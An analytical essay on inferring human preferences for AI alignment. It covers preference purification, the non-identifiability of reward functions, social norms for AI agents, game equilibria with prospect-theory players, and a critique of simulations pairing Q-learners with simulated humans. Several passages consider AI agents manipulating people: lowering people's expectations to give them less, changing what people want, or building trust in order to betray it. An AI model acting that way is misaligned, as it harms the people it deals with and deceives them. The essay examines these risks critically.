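Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and use that as the measure of the person's welfare. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a proposal of this kind by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor fits prospect theory to the patient's earlier answers about hypothetical treatments, replaces the fitted probability weights and loss aversion with the values that expected utility theory implies, and chooses accordingly.

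If a modeller applies the same procedure to the insurance buyer, removing the probability weights but keeping the usual exponent of 0.88, the corrected buyer will pay only about $3.30 to avoid the risk. They would turn down insurance at its fair price of $5, and it is hard to believe that an anxious buyer really wanted that. If the modeller also treats the exponent as a mistake, the corrected buyer will pay exactly $5. The person's supposed true preference therefore depends on which parameters the modeller decides to correct.

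Infante and colleagues reject the whole approach. They cite an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Loss aversion explains the difference, and the two values are hard to reconcile, but the data don't show that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low. To correct either value, an economist has to assume that everyone has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, and that psychology only interferes with it. Infante and colleagues see no reason to believe this agent exists. They imagine an otherwise ordinary person with perfect intelligence, memory and self-control, and ask whether he would be any less drawn to a cream cake at the front of the counter.

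They do accept correction where there is an objective standard, such as when a household picks a more expensive tariff for the same electricity. By this test, an agent could correct a false belief about a risk, but it would have no standard for correcting a dislike of losses.

Correction is also open to abuse. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) raises the possibility that designers could use it to remove inconvenient feedback. The danger is greater in a mixed-motive game, because an agent that profits from low offers also profits from treating every refusal as a mistake.

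Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a more cautious rule that never overrules a person's choices. Roughly, one option counts as better than another only if the person never picks the other when both are available. Someone with both of the median mug valuations prefers $8 to the mug and the mug to $2, however the experimenter puts the question. At $5 they would take the money in one version and keep the mug in the other, so the rule doesn't rank the two. An agent that followed the rule would have to leave that choice to the person. Bernheim and Rangel also suggest discarding choices that people made while unable to take in the relevant information, but then somebody has to decide which ones to discard.

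Sometimes the dispute makes little difference to a decision. In *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, Reck and Seibold (2026) studied German workers, who tend to treat the normal retirement age as a reference point. They found that small increases in that age improved welfare, while the effects of paying people to retire later were ambiguous. In an earlier version, they concluded that lowering people's reference points generally makes them better off, whereas the effects of price changes depend strongly on whether reference dependence counts as a bias. A bargaining agent could make dangerous use of the conclusion about reference points by lowering people's expectations, giving them less, and then pointing out that they were satisfied.

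The agent could ask people what they prefer. When the client is conscious, Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend that an interviewer point out inconsistent answers and invite the client to reconsider. But the mug experiment shows that an answer can depend heavily on the wording of the question. In bargaining, a responder whom the agent asks for their lowest acceptable offer also has a reason to overstate it, and an honest answer would tell the agent exactly how little it can offer without being rejected.

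### Why watching people does not settle the question

An agent might hope to avoid asking by observing people for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation would be enough. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour π:

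$$p(R) = \pi$$

The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and carelessness. Armstrong and Mindermann give the agent perfect knowledge of π, so it can predict what the person will do in every situation. It still can't work out R, because any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. For someone who turns down $1 out of $10, it might consider these explanations:

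| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Money and equal treatment | Well |
| Only money | Badly when they feel insulted |
| The reverse of money and equal treatment | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |

With suitable details, all four explanations also predict the same behaviour in every other game, so no further experiment could tell them apart. But an agent would treat the person very differently depending on which explanation it accepted. It would take the dollar on the person's behalf if it accepted the second, and try to make the person poor if it accepted the third.

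Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that this favours absurd ones. A program can describe the person's behaviour and add that they want nothing, or that they get a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else. On the second account, as Armstrong put it in a talk, every decision we make is the best we could have made. Either addition takes only a few lines. A sensible explanation has to record how strong each bias is in each situation, which probably takes many more.

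Simplicity also fails to separate a person's wants from their opposite. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its reverse. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and can't learn these from observation alone. People must already share such assumptions, since they often agree when someone is being irrational.

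Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal reasons for thinking that sensible explanations are longer, and the length of a program depends on the computer language. Their argument might also rule out inferences that people make successfully. A physicist could split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in equally silly ways, for instance by having no laws and listing every event as a starting condition, yet physicists find useful laws. The minus-sign result is harder to dispute, because it holds in any language that can express a reversal briefly.

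Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply by assuming resource rationality instead, meaning that people make sensible use of limited time, attention and memory. An agent that assumes this has little reason to think people are trying to fail, and it gives more weight to choices people made after long thought. This suggests that if people still refuse a fifth of a large sum after a day's reflection, the agent should treat the refusal as a preference. If they stop paying $8 for the insurance once somebody explains that the average loss is $5, they were probably making a mistake.

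This approach is reasonable, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because it supplies the kind of normative assumption they asked for. They had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply in practice. Reflection also doesn't always produce agreement. They cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky on a choice problem like the one Tversky and Kahneman later gave to money managers. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

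In practice, an agent may not need perfect knowledge of how people choose. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that a robot often inferred people's goals better when it modelled the right type of irrationality, even with the wrong parameter value, although somebody still had to tell it which behaviour was irrational.

### Rules for dealing with people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether expected utility theory should be the standard for what counts as a mistake. The theory requires a person to be able to rank every pair of options, but someone choosing between political freedom and material security may have no ranking. The usual objection to such gaps is that other people could lead the person through a series of trades that leaves them worse off. The person can avoid this by never accepting an option they like less than one they have already turned down. *Toward a Theory of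 Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes the related complaint that rational choice theory addresses what people should do to maximise utility, when the question is what they care about.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their social role, negotiated and agreed on by the people affected, rather than aim to satisfy preferences. They accept that an agent can learn and maximise a reward function in a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. Human negotiators already follow such norms, which let them keep their lowest price secret but forbid them to lie about the goods. A norm for bargaining agents could let them predict that a low offer will fail, but forbid them to build up trust in order to betray it in the last round. People could agree on this norm without first deciding whether loss aversion is a preference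 or a mistake.

Agreeing on the norms would be hard because the insurance seller and the anxious buyer want different ones. A negotiating agent also has duties to its client, who may be paying for the kind of advantage that a norm would forbid.

Norms would also have to cover influence over what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a test based only on satisfied preferences can't distinguish an agent that respects people from one that has changed what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that if designers ignore such influence, exerting it will probably be the best strategy under standard objectives. Even Dezfouli and colleagues' trustee, which was meant to equalise earnings, aimed to change how much people invested.

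One possible norm is that an agent may influence people only in ways that would still work if they knew its goal. The equal-earnings trustee would probably meet this norm, since investors who knew its goal would have had more reason to trust it. But investors who knew the other trustee's goal would have sent it nothing in the last round, and perhaps nothing in earlier rounds either.

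## What equilibrium theory predicts when only one player maximises expected utility

Equilibrium theory assumes that the players know the game and each other's preferences, and that each plays a best response. It doesn't require the preferences to be standard, so a theorist can pair an expected-utility agent with a prospect-theory human and work out what each should do. In some games the human's psychology makes no difference. In others it changes the equilibrium, often by changing what the agent does, and in a few it leaves no Nash equilibrium.

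### Equilibria in fixed actions

When both players use fixed actions, neither faces any risk. Each compares certain payoffs, and a prospect-theory person with a fixed reference point prefers the larger one. In *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players*, Phade and Anantharam (2020) point out that fixed-action equilibria therefore don't depend on the reference point, the value function or the probability weights. Mutual defection is still the equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the fixed-action equilibria of the Stag Hunt and Chicken are also unchanged.

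Fairness can change these equilibria, because an inequity-averse person ranks outcomes differently even when they involve no risk. If both players are sufficiently inequity-averse, the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. But one such person can't sustain cooperation with an agent that maximises expected payoff, because the agent defects whatever the person does.

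Even if an equilibrium still exists, it may be harder to reach. In the Stag Hunt, an expected-utility player hunts stag if the other player is more than 50% likely to do so. A human modelled with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters and a reference point of zero needs to be about 74% sure. If the reference point is 1, the payoff that hunting hare guarantees, the threshold rises to about 83%, because getting nothing now counts as a loss. If an agent hunts stag 70% of the time, an expected-utility partner would therefore hunt stag too, but this human would hunt hare.

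Metzger and Rieger (2018) argue in *Non-cooperative games with prospect theory players and dominated strategies* that cumulative prospect theory can make a player choose a dominated action, whereas the original 1979 theory can't. This seems to threaten even the result for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the original theory, each action of the other player gets the same weight whichever action the person is considering, so an action that pays less whatever the other player does must be valued lower. The cumulative theory ranks each action's outcomes separately, so the weight given to the same action of the other player can differ between the person's own actions.

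In their example, a woman with a reference point of 7 chooses between an action that always pays 5 and one that pays 6 or 7 with equal probability. The second action always pays more, but one of its outcomes is a loss and the other isn't, and the theory weights losses and gains separately. Each 50% chance therefore gets a weight of about 0.35, and the two weights add up to only 0.71. This gives the second action a value of 4.6, so she chooses the first.

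The example depends on using the payoff itself as the value, so that receiving exactly the reference point counts as 7, whereas standard prospect theory counts it as zero. Under the standard definition, she chooses between a certain loss of 2 and an even chance of losing 1 or nothing, and she takes the better action whatever the weights. Phade and Anantharam (2017), in *On the Geometry of Nash and Correlated Equilibria with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Preferences*, use this definition and state that the theory always favours an option that improves some outcomes and worsens none. The argument for defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore still holds.

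In Metzger and Rieger's second example, the person prefers a certain payoff of 1 to tossing a coin between two other actions, although the coin toss pays 1.5 on average whatever the opponent does. This preference requires a much more distorted weighting curve than the usual one (γ of one third instead of 0.61). The choice is also less strange, since a sufficiently risk-averse expected-utility player could make it too.

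### When a player won't randomise

Mixed strategies are harder to handle. An expected-utility player who is indifferent between two actions is equally happy to toss a coin between them, because the coin's expected utility is the average of two equal numbers. This is an instance of betweenness, the property that a mixture of two gambles is never better than both or worse than both. Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium uses this property. Phade and Anantharam prove in their 2020 paper that a cumulative prospect theory player has it only if their probability weights are undistorted, which makes them an expected-utility player.

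The violation can go in either direction. One of their imagined players, Alice, values a 34% chance of $20,000 at 969 on her own scale and a 17% chance of $30,000 at 932. If a device picks the first gamble 16 times in 17 and the second otherwise, she values the mixture at 1,023, more than either gamble alone, because it gives her a 1% chance of $30,000 and she overweights that small chance. But she has to let the device decide for her, because if it picks the second gamble and she is still free to choose, she will switch to the first.

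Another player, Charlie, values two gambles at exactly 2 each and an even mixture of them at 1.985. He would rather have either one than toss a coin for it. A player like Charlie can leave a game without a Nash equilibrium, as Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, showed. In Crawford's game the column player pays the row player the following amounts:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
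| Top | a | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | b |

Both a and b are positive, and they are unequal. The row player wants to match Top with Left or Bottom with Right, and the column player wants to avoid this. Whatever fixed actions they choose, one of them wants to change, so there is no equilibrium in fixed actions. The best reply to a fixed action here is another fixed action, so both players must randomise in any equilibrium. But if at least one of them always dislikes mixing, as Charlie does in his example, that player will never randomise, and the game has no Nash equilibrium.

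The exception is a = b. If each player then picks each action half the time, the other faces the same even chance of a or nothing whatever they do, including randomising. Crawford found it "somewhat startling" that this equilibrium exists when games with almost the same payoffs have none. Waldner and colleagues' version of the counterexample has −1 where Crawford has b. Top is then better for the row player in both columns, so their version has an ordinary equilibrium in fixed actions.

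The experiments that Crawford reviews don't show whether people are more like Alice or Charlie. In one, by Coombs and Huang, 45% of the observations violated betweenness. Of these, 59% were consistent with liking mixtures and 41% with disliking them. A Nash equilibrium still exists if every player likes mixing or is neutral about it.

Phade and Anantharam's 2020 paper also has an example with one prospect-theory player and one expected-utility player. The human chooses the row and the agent the column, and the human's payoff comes first:

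| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |

The agent will randomise only if the human plays Top exactly half the time. If the agent plays Right less than 34% of the time, this human prefers to play Top every time. Above 34%, the human prefers a randomising device that plays Bottom at least 99.6% of the time and Top otherwise, because the human overweights the small chance of winning 4. Since the human's preferred strategy jumps at 34%, it is never half and half, so no pair of randomised strategies are best responses to each other.

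### Equilibrium in beliefs

Crawford's solution was to treat a mixed strategy as the opponent's uncertainty about what a player will do, even if the player knows exactly. In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, a player who mixes is as uncertain about their own action as the opponent is. In an equilibrium in beliefs, each player's belief about the other assigns probability only to the other's best responses, and each knows what the other believes. In the last game, the agent plays Right 34% of the time, and the human has two equally good plans, which the agent considers about equally likely.

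Crawford proved that an equilibrium in beliefs exists in every finite game whose players have continuous preferences, and that it is the same as a Nash equilibrium when no player dislikes mixing. Keskin (2016) proved existence for prospect-theory players in *Equilibrium Notions for Agents with Cumulative Prospect Theory Preferences*. As Waldner and colleagues summarise it, Leclerc's 2014 thesis covered reference points that depend on how the game is played, and found that an equilibrium in beliefs still exists if each player's reference point stays within fixed bounds and changes continuously with the players' strategies.

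The continuity matters even for someone choosing alone. Metzger and Rieger describe a person who can take 1 or 2, and whose reference point is 1 if they have any chance of taking the 1 and 2 if they have none. Taking the 2 for certain brings no feeling of gain, because the person already counts on it. If they leave a one-in-a-million chance of taking the 1, they still get the 2 almost every time, and it feels like a gain. A one-in-a-billion chance is better still. The person has no best choice, because there is no smallest chance above zero.

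Theorists have also let the equilibrium determine the reference point. *Loss Aversion Equilibrium* (Shalev, 1997) defines two such equilibria, which differ in how players update their reference points during the game. This is more realistic than a reference point fixed at zero, since people who play a game often come to expect something from it. It also adds an assumption that may be wrong, and in the next game that assumption determines whether the human gains or loses.

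### Ochs' game

Ochs' game takes its name from the economist who used it in experiments. The human picks the row and the agent picks the column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let p be the probability that the human plays Top and q the probability that the agent plays Left. The agent gets 1 − p on average from Left and p from Right, so it mixes only when p = ½. If the human also maximises expected payoff, they get 4q on average from Top and 1 − q from Bottom, so they mix only when q = 1/5. Waldner and colleagues print these two figures in the opposite order. In equilibrium, the human averages 0.80 and the agent 0.50.

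Now give the human Tversky and Kahneman's parameters and a reference point of zero. Top is worth 4^0.88 w⁺(q), and Bottom is worth w⁺(1 − q). The formulas for the two weights have the same denominator, which cancels, so the human is indifferent when

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{0.61} = 4^{-0.88}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{q}{1-q} = 4^{-0.88/0.61} \approx 0.135$$

This gives q ≈ 0.12. The human's average payoff, half of 4q plus half of 1 − q, falls to about 0.68. The agent still gets 0.50.

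So the human's preferences change how often the agent plays Left, but not how often the human plays Top or Bottom. If the agent kept playing Left a fifth of the time, the human would treat that 20% as about 26% and the 80% chance of winning 1 with Bottom as about 61%, and would always play Top. The agent would respond by always playing Right, and the human would get nothing. The human stops preferring Top only when the agent has cut Left to 12%. Loss aversion plays no part, because the game has no losses when the reference point is zero. The drop in q comes from the weighting curve, since the exponent of 0.88 by itself would have raised q slightly, to 0.23.

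If the players swap roles, so that the human chooses the column and the agent chooses the row, the human's psychology has no effect on the equilibrium. The column player wins either 1 or nothing, so anyone who prefers a better chance of winning 1 is indifferent between the columns at p = ½. The agent is indifferent between the rows at q = 1/5, so the equilibrium is the standard one.

Noise in the human's choices also leaves the equilibrium unchanged, as long as the agent plays exact best responses. A quantal-response human plays Top half the time only when Top and Bottom have the same expected payoff, which again means q = 1/5, whatever the human's precision.

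The table compares four models of the human row player under equilibrium in beliefs. In every case, the human plays Top half the time and the agent's average payoff is 0.50.

| Model of the human | Agent plays Left | Human's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 20% | 0.80 |
| Prospect theory, reference point zero | 12% | 0.68 |
| Prospect theory, reference point at expected payoff | 24% | 0.86 |
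| Inequity aversion, α = 0.467 and β = 0.331 | 27% | 0.90 |

The third row uses the human's average payoff in the equilibrium itself as the reference point. Getting nothing is now a loss, and Top leads to this more often than Bottom does, so the agent has to play Left more often to keep the human indifferent. The human earns more than an expected-utility player would. In the last row, which uses Nunnari and Pozzi's average estimates, the human dislikes outcomes in which only the agent wins, and Top also leads to these more often than Bottom does.

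So knowing that the human follows prospect theory is not enough to tell whether they do better or worse than standard theory predicts. *Noncooperative Games With Prospect Theoretic Preferences* (2025) proposes a "Price of Irrationality" to measure the loss from irrational behaviour in games where the payoffs themselves are uncertain. A simple comparison of the human's average payoffs in Ochs' game would show a 15% loss with a reference point of zero and a gain with the other reference point. Le Cadre and colleagues (2025), whom Waldner and colleagues cite, also study how prospect theory and other forms of irrationality affect Nash equilibria.

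Waldner and colleagues report that in Leclerc's own equilibrium in beliefs for this game, the agent plays Left about 5% of the time. None of the calculations above gives that figure. The reference rule they describe, the expected payoff in equilibrium, moves the answer away from 5%, to 24%. A reference point of zero would give 5% if the weighting parameter γ were about 0.41, or if the top-left payoff were nearly 8. Leclerc may have used different parameters or a different version of the game, since Waldner and colleagues introduce the top-left payoff as an adjustable number, c, and set it to 4.

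They also report Leclerc's finding that Ochs' game has no Nash equilibrium when the players have prospect-theory preferences. This too must depend on the details, because the game does have a Nash equilibrium in deliberate randomisation with the standard parameters and a reference point of zero. The human is then more like Alice than Charlie, and prefers an even coin toss between Top and Bottom to either action alone if the agent plays Left about 14% of the time. The difference between 12% and 14% comes only from whether the human chooses an action directly or by coin toss.

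The same logic has an odd consequence in Chicken. In the mixed equilibrium between two expected-utility players, each swerves 90% of the time. If a prospect-theory human with a reference point of zero replaces one of them, the human still swerves 90% of the time, but the agent now swerves about 98% of the time. This is because a human who dreads a crash will consider going straight only if the other driver is almost certain to swerve. One would expect that dread to make the human drive more carefully instead. This mismatch is a good reason to doubt that mixed equilibria describe how people play Chicken, especially since the game also has two equilibria in fixed actions, which the human's fear doesn't affect.

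### Signals and learning

So far the players have chosen independently. In a *correlated* equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately tells each player their own action, and neither wants to disobey. A traffic light can be the mediator in Chicken. If it signals one driver, picked with equal probability, to go straight and the other to swerve, both obey and they never crash. Each driver's average payoff is 0, compared with −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium.

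The traffic light still works with a prospect-theory driver, since each signal tells the driver exactly what the other driver will do. In larger games, prospect-theory players change what a mediator can achieve. Under expected utility, a lottery between two correlated equilibria is itself a correlated equilibrium, so the set of correlated equilibria is connected and has no holes. Phade and Anantharam (2017) show that with prospect-theory players the set can break into separate pieces, though in games with two players and two actions each it stays connected and has no holes.

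Correlated equilibrium matters for learning agents because their play can converge to it without anyone computing an equilibrium. Foster and Vohra showed that if each player makes *calibrated* forecasts of the others' actions (things forecast at 30% happen 30% of the time) and plays a best response to those forecasts, the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria over many rounds.

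Phade and Anantharam (2018), in *Learning in Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Preferences*, found that this fails for prospect-theory players. A player might switch between two forecasts and find the same action best under both. A record of their play shows only that action, paired with the average of the two forecasts. The action is also best under the average forecast if the player maximises expected utility, but it may not be for a prospect-theory player, so the record can look like a mistake even though every choice was a best response. Play then approaches a larger set of equilibria, in which the mediator may send any signals, not just recommended actions. To infer preferences from such a record, an observer would have to know what the person expected in each round.

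Phade and Anantharam also studied regret, which champion poker programs minimise. A player has no regret if, looking back at all the rounds in which they chose a given action, they wouldn't rather have chosen a different one throughout. An expected-utility player can always learn in a way that makes this regret vanish, whatever the opponents do. Phade and Anantharam give a game in which a player who judges regret by prospect theory has no strategy that guarantees this. In that game, an expected-utility agent could still eliminate its regret by its own standard, while the person it plays might never eliminate theirs as prospect theory measures it.

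## What simulations of payoff-maximising and prospect-theory players show

When a game has several equilibria, equilibrium theory doesn't determine which one the players will reach, or whether players who learn from experience will reach any. Waldner and colleagues studied this by simulating games between Q-learners and players that follow prospect theory. The prospect-theory players, which stand in for humans, are programs with Tversky and Kahneman's standard parameters. Waldner and colleagues present the work as an early framework for comparing the two kinds of preference, not as a prediction of how people will behave.

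In most of the games, prospect theory changed few of the simulated humans' choices, and neither they nor the payoff-maximising agents consistently earned more. The simulations also produced some odd behaviour, much of which comes from details of the programs and would probably appear even without prospect theory.

### Three simulated players

The AI is a plain Q-learner, with one estimate for each of its actions.

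The Learning Human is also a Q-learner, but it keeps a separate estimate for every combination of its own action and the other player's, and it forms a belief about how often the other player takes each action. It learns from ordinary payoffs and uses prospect theory only to choose an action. For each of its actions, it treats the estimates as outcomes and its beliefs as their probabilities, measures the outcomes from a reference point, and applies the value function and the decision weights.

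Suppose the Learning Human is playing the Stag Hunt and believes that the other player hunts stag 60% of the time. Its estimates equal the payoffs, and its reference point is zero. Hunting stag is worth 1.8 on average and hunting hare 1.6, so a payoff maximiser would hunt stag. Under prospect theory, stag is worth about 1.25 and hare about 1.40, so the Learning Human hunts hare. Waldner and colleagues counted how often the two calculations disagreed like this.

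The player's reference point is a running average of its own payoffs, a running average of the opponent's payoffs, or the value it expects given its beliefs. Each new round has a 5% weight in a running average, so the averages mostly reflect the last few dozen rounds.

The Aware Human knows the payoff matrix and does not learn. It works out the other player's best reply to each of its own actions, then picks the action that gives it the highest prospect-theory value given that reply.

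If the values of a player's two actions are within 0.1 of each other, the player chooses between them with nearly equal probability. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, and the final results are averages over the last 5,000. In one version of each game the players had no memory of earlier rounds, and in the other they could respond to the last two. The learners explored less often over time, though the decay rate that Waldner and colleagues list would leave them exploring about 2.4% of the time at the end, not 1%.

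### The AI against the Learning Human

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the AI and the Learning Human both defected, with or without memory. Players sometimes cooperated in other pairings. For example, a Learning Human without memory cooperated with an Aware Human about 10% of the time when its reference point followed the opponent's payoffs. Waldner and colleagues could not explain this. The cause must lie in the learning, because prospect theory can't explain cooperation when defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

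Matching Pennies is a heads-or-tails game in which the winner gets 1 and the loser nothing, and in equilibrium both players choose each side half the time. Without memory, the AI departed from this equilibrium under all three reference rules, and the Learning Human earned more. The Learning Human may have earned more only because it adapts faster, which would help in a guessing game even without prospect theory. Its beliefs move halfway to a new pattern of play in about 14 rounds, whereas the AI, with a step size of 0.01, must take an action about 69 times before its estimate for that action moves halfway.

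With memory, the Learning Human sometimes played one side nine times in ten, yet the two players' earnings stayed close, with the largest gap a 10% advantage for the AI under one rule. Waldner and colleagues were surprised that such lopsided play did not reduce earnings, but some of it was against the Aware Human, who chose each side half the time, so every strategy earns exactly ½ on average against that opponent.

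In the Stag Hunt, mixed pairs hunted stag more than two AIs did in some conditions, but not in all. Without memory, the AI and the Learning Human both hunted stag under the two running-average rules and hare under the expected-value rule, while two AIs always hunted hare. With memory, most pairings hunted stag, but two AIs split their choices evenly between stag and hare, and so did the mixed pair when the reference point followed the opponent's payoffs.

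With a reference point of zero, prospect-theory preferences make cooperation harder in this game, because a player with them needs more confidence in its partner than a payoff maximiser does before it will hunt stag. These preferences also changed at most about 0.4% of choices. The cooperation is more likely due to the Learning Human's separate estimates for each combination of actions. It can learn that hunting stag together pays 3 even while its partner often hunts hare, whereas the AI learns only the average payoff from hunting stag.

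In Battle of the Sexes, two people want to go out together but disagree about where. Both get 0 if they go to different places. If they go to the same one, the person who prefers it gets 3 and the other gets 2. The Learning Human did worst here. Without memory, under both running-average rules, it went to the AI's favourite place nine times in ten and otherwise to its own favourite, where the AI never went. It averaged about 1.8 per round and the AI 2.7.

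Poor estimates explain the Learning Human's choices better than low sensitivity to payoffs does. The Learning Human keeps separate estimates for five ranges of its reference point, and it may have visited some of them rarely. Waldner and colleagues suggest instead that it hardly noticed the difference between the two actions, because both were far above its reference point, where prospect theory makes people less sensitive. But going along with the AI earns 2 points more per round than refusing, and the value function flattens so slowly that the reference point would have to be more than 20 billion points away before a gap of 2 counted as a tie.

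With memory, the outcome depended on which player chose the row. When the AI did, it got its favourite outcome under both running-average rules. When the Learning Human did, each player went to each place half the time. The same frequencies would result if the players tossed coins independently, earning 1.25 each per round on average, or if they took turns, earning 2.5 each.

In Chicken, when players could remember earlier rounds, each player swerved about 80% of the time in some pairs and about 60% in others. Waldner and colleagues describe these as mixed strategies. But two drivers who each swerved 60% of the time independently would crash in 16% of rounds and average a payoff of −1.6. Pairs of learners using the two running-average rules averaged about zero, so they can't have crashed often. They were probably using their memory of earlier rounds to avoid going straight together.

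When the players had no memory, games of Chicken mostly ended with one driver swerving and the other going straight. The Learning Human earned more than the AI under two of the three reference rules, even though a player that dreads crashes might be expected to earn less. The higher earner may simply be whichever player settled on going straight first, since a driver has no crash to fear once the other reliably swerves.

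Ochs' game has a single, mixed equilibrium. Without memory, some pairings ended with each player choosing each action half the time, and others with the row player choosing Top half the time and the column player choosing Left about 10% of the time. With memory, the resting points included one with Top at 50% and Left at 20%, which is the standard equilibrium once its coordinates are in the right order. Waldner and colleagues nevertheless read the spread of outcomes as evidence that prospect theory disturbs the equilibrium.

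The resting point with Left at 10% is close to the prediction of prospect theory with a reference point of zero, which is about 12%. If pairs with a Learning Human choosing the row ended there and pairs of AIs did not, that would be evidence for the theory.

### When prospect theory changes a choice

Payoff maximisation and prospect theory lead to different choices only for certain beliefs about the other player, such as the 60% in the Stag Hunt example. For each game, the table gives the range of these beliefs when payoffs are known exactly and the reference point is zero, alongside the highest rate of changed choices in the simulations.

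| Game | Beliefs for which the choice changes | Highest reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | None | Negligible |
| Matching Pennies | None | Almost 10%, with memory |
| Stag Hunt | Other hunts stag 50–74% of the time | 0.4% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Other goes to the human's favourite place 36–40% of the time | Negligible, with memory |
| Chicken | Other swerves 90–98% of the time | Over 7%, with memory |
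| Ochs' game, human picks the row | Other plays Left 12–20% of the time | Almost 50%, without memory |

These ranges explain much of the pattern. Once a pair has settled on hunting stag, each player is nearly certain that the other will hunt stag, and that belief is well outside the range. In Ochs' game, players cannot settle on a fixed action. If play hovers between the two theories' equilibria, with Left chosen 12% to 20% of the time, the best actions under the two theories differ almost all the time. By Waldner and colleagues' figures, the rate in Ochs' game is five to seven times the rates in Matching Pennies and Chicken, although they describe it as two orders of magnitude higher than in any other game.

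Matching Pennies doesn't fit this pattern. Both actions offer a chance at the same prize, so prospect theory prefers the action with the better chance of winning, just as a payoff maximiser does. If the Learning Human's estimates matched the payoffs, prospect theory would never change a choice in the version without memory, yet Waldner and colleagues report changes there under every reference rule. They excluded exact ties from the count, but small errors in the estimates would remain, and these are enough to make the two calculations disagree when the actions are nearly equal.

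A low rate at the end of a run also doesn't prove that prospect theory had no effect. The published rates for Matching Pennies and Ochs' game cover the last 5,000 steps, when most learners had settled. In a Stag Hunt, a few changed choices in the first thousand rounds could decide whether a pair ends up hunting stag or hare, but a rate measured at the end wouldn't include them.

### Learned values have no fixed zero

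Applying prospect theory requires classifying each outcome as a gain or a loss. The Learning Human can't do this reliably, because in its version of Q-learning only the differences between estimates are meaningful. If every estimate were 100 points higher, the update rule would make the same corrections, so the overall level of the estimates can drift.

The level of the estimates doesn't affect a payoff maximiser, which only compares them with each other, but it is crucial for a prospect-theory player. Under the two running-average rules, the Learning Human subtracts an average payoff per round from estimates whose level is arbitrary, so the result doesn't reliably distinguish gains from losses.

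Payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma lie between −3 and 0, but some reference points drifted above 20 or below −30 under the expected-value rule, which sets them from the learned estimates. In Chicken with a reference point of zero, the prospect-theory formula can change the value of an action by at most about 7, but Waldner and colleagues measured changes in the hundreds when the Learning Human played the Aware Human.

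Loss aversion affects a choice only if some outcomes are above the reference point and some below. If every outcome is a loss, the loss-aversion parameter multiplies them all by 2.25, which leaves their order unchanged, and if every outcome is a gain, the parameter isn't used. A Learning Human whose estimates have moved far from its reference point therefore plays without loss aversion, though it still distorts probabilities. The expected-value rule moves the reference point along with the estimates, so of the three rules it gives the fairest test.

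Even there, the comparison with the AI mixes several differences together. The Learning Human has beliefs and a reference point that it treats as part of its situation, and the AI has neither. The Learning Human also has more estimates to learn: 320 with two rounds of memory, compared with the AI's 32. Each run had only 50,000 steps, so the Learning Human updated each estimate about 156 times on average, and many estimates will have been updated far less often.

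A simple control would separate these effects from those of prospect theory. Setting the loss-aversion parameter, the exponents and the weighting parameters to 1 would turn the Learning Human into a payoff maximiser with the same beliefs and the same table, which could then be run against the AI. Waldner and colleagues published their code but do not report such a run.

### Why the Aware Humans crashed

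Waldner and colleagues used pairs of fully informed players, called Aware Humans, as their baseline for prospect-theory play. In Chicken, two Aware Humans crashed in every round. The crashes came from the decision rule rather than from prospect theory, and the same rule would make two payoff maximisers crash in every round too.

The Aware Human assumes that its opponent will best-respond to whatever it does. It expects to get −1 if it swerves, because the opponent would go straight, and 1 if it goes straight, because the opponent would swerve, so it goes straight. When its opponent is also an Aware Human, both go straight and get −10. Neither learns, so they do the same in the next round.

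This calculation does not depend on prospect theory. The value function always rises with the payoff, so a payoff maximiser and a loss-averse player both prefer 1 to −1, whatever the reference point. The rule also assumes the opponent's reply is certain, so there are no probabilities to distort.

Battle of the Sexes works out similarly. Each Aware Human expects the other to follow it, so it goes to its own favourite place, where it would get 3 instead of 2. They end up in different places and earn nothing in all 50,000 rounds. In the Stag Hunt, the same mistaken assumption helps them. Each expects the other to join in, so both hunt stag as if they trusted each other.

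The rule makes sense for someone who moves first and whose move the other player can see, like the defender in a security game. These games are simultaneous, so an Aware Human is wrong to expect the other player to respond to its move. Against learners, however, sticking to one move works well. An Aware Human always goes straight in Chicken, and the learners come to swerve because they do better that way. It also got its preferred outcome against every learner in Battle of the Sexes. A payoff maximiser following the same rule would have done just as well.

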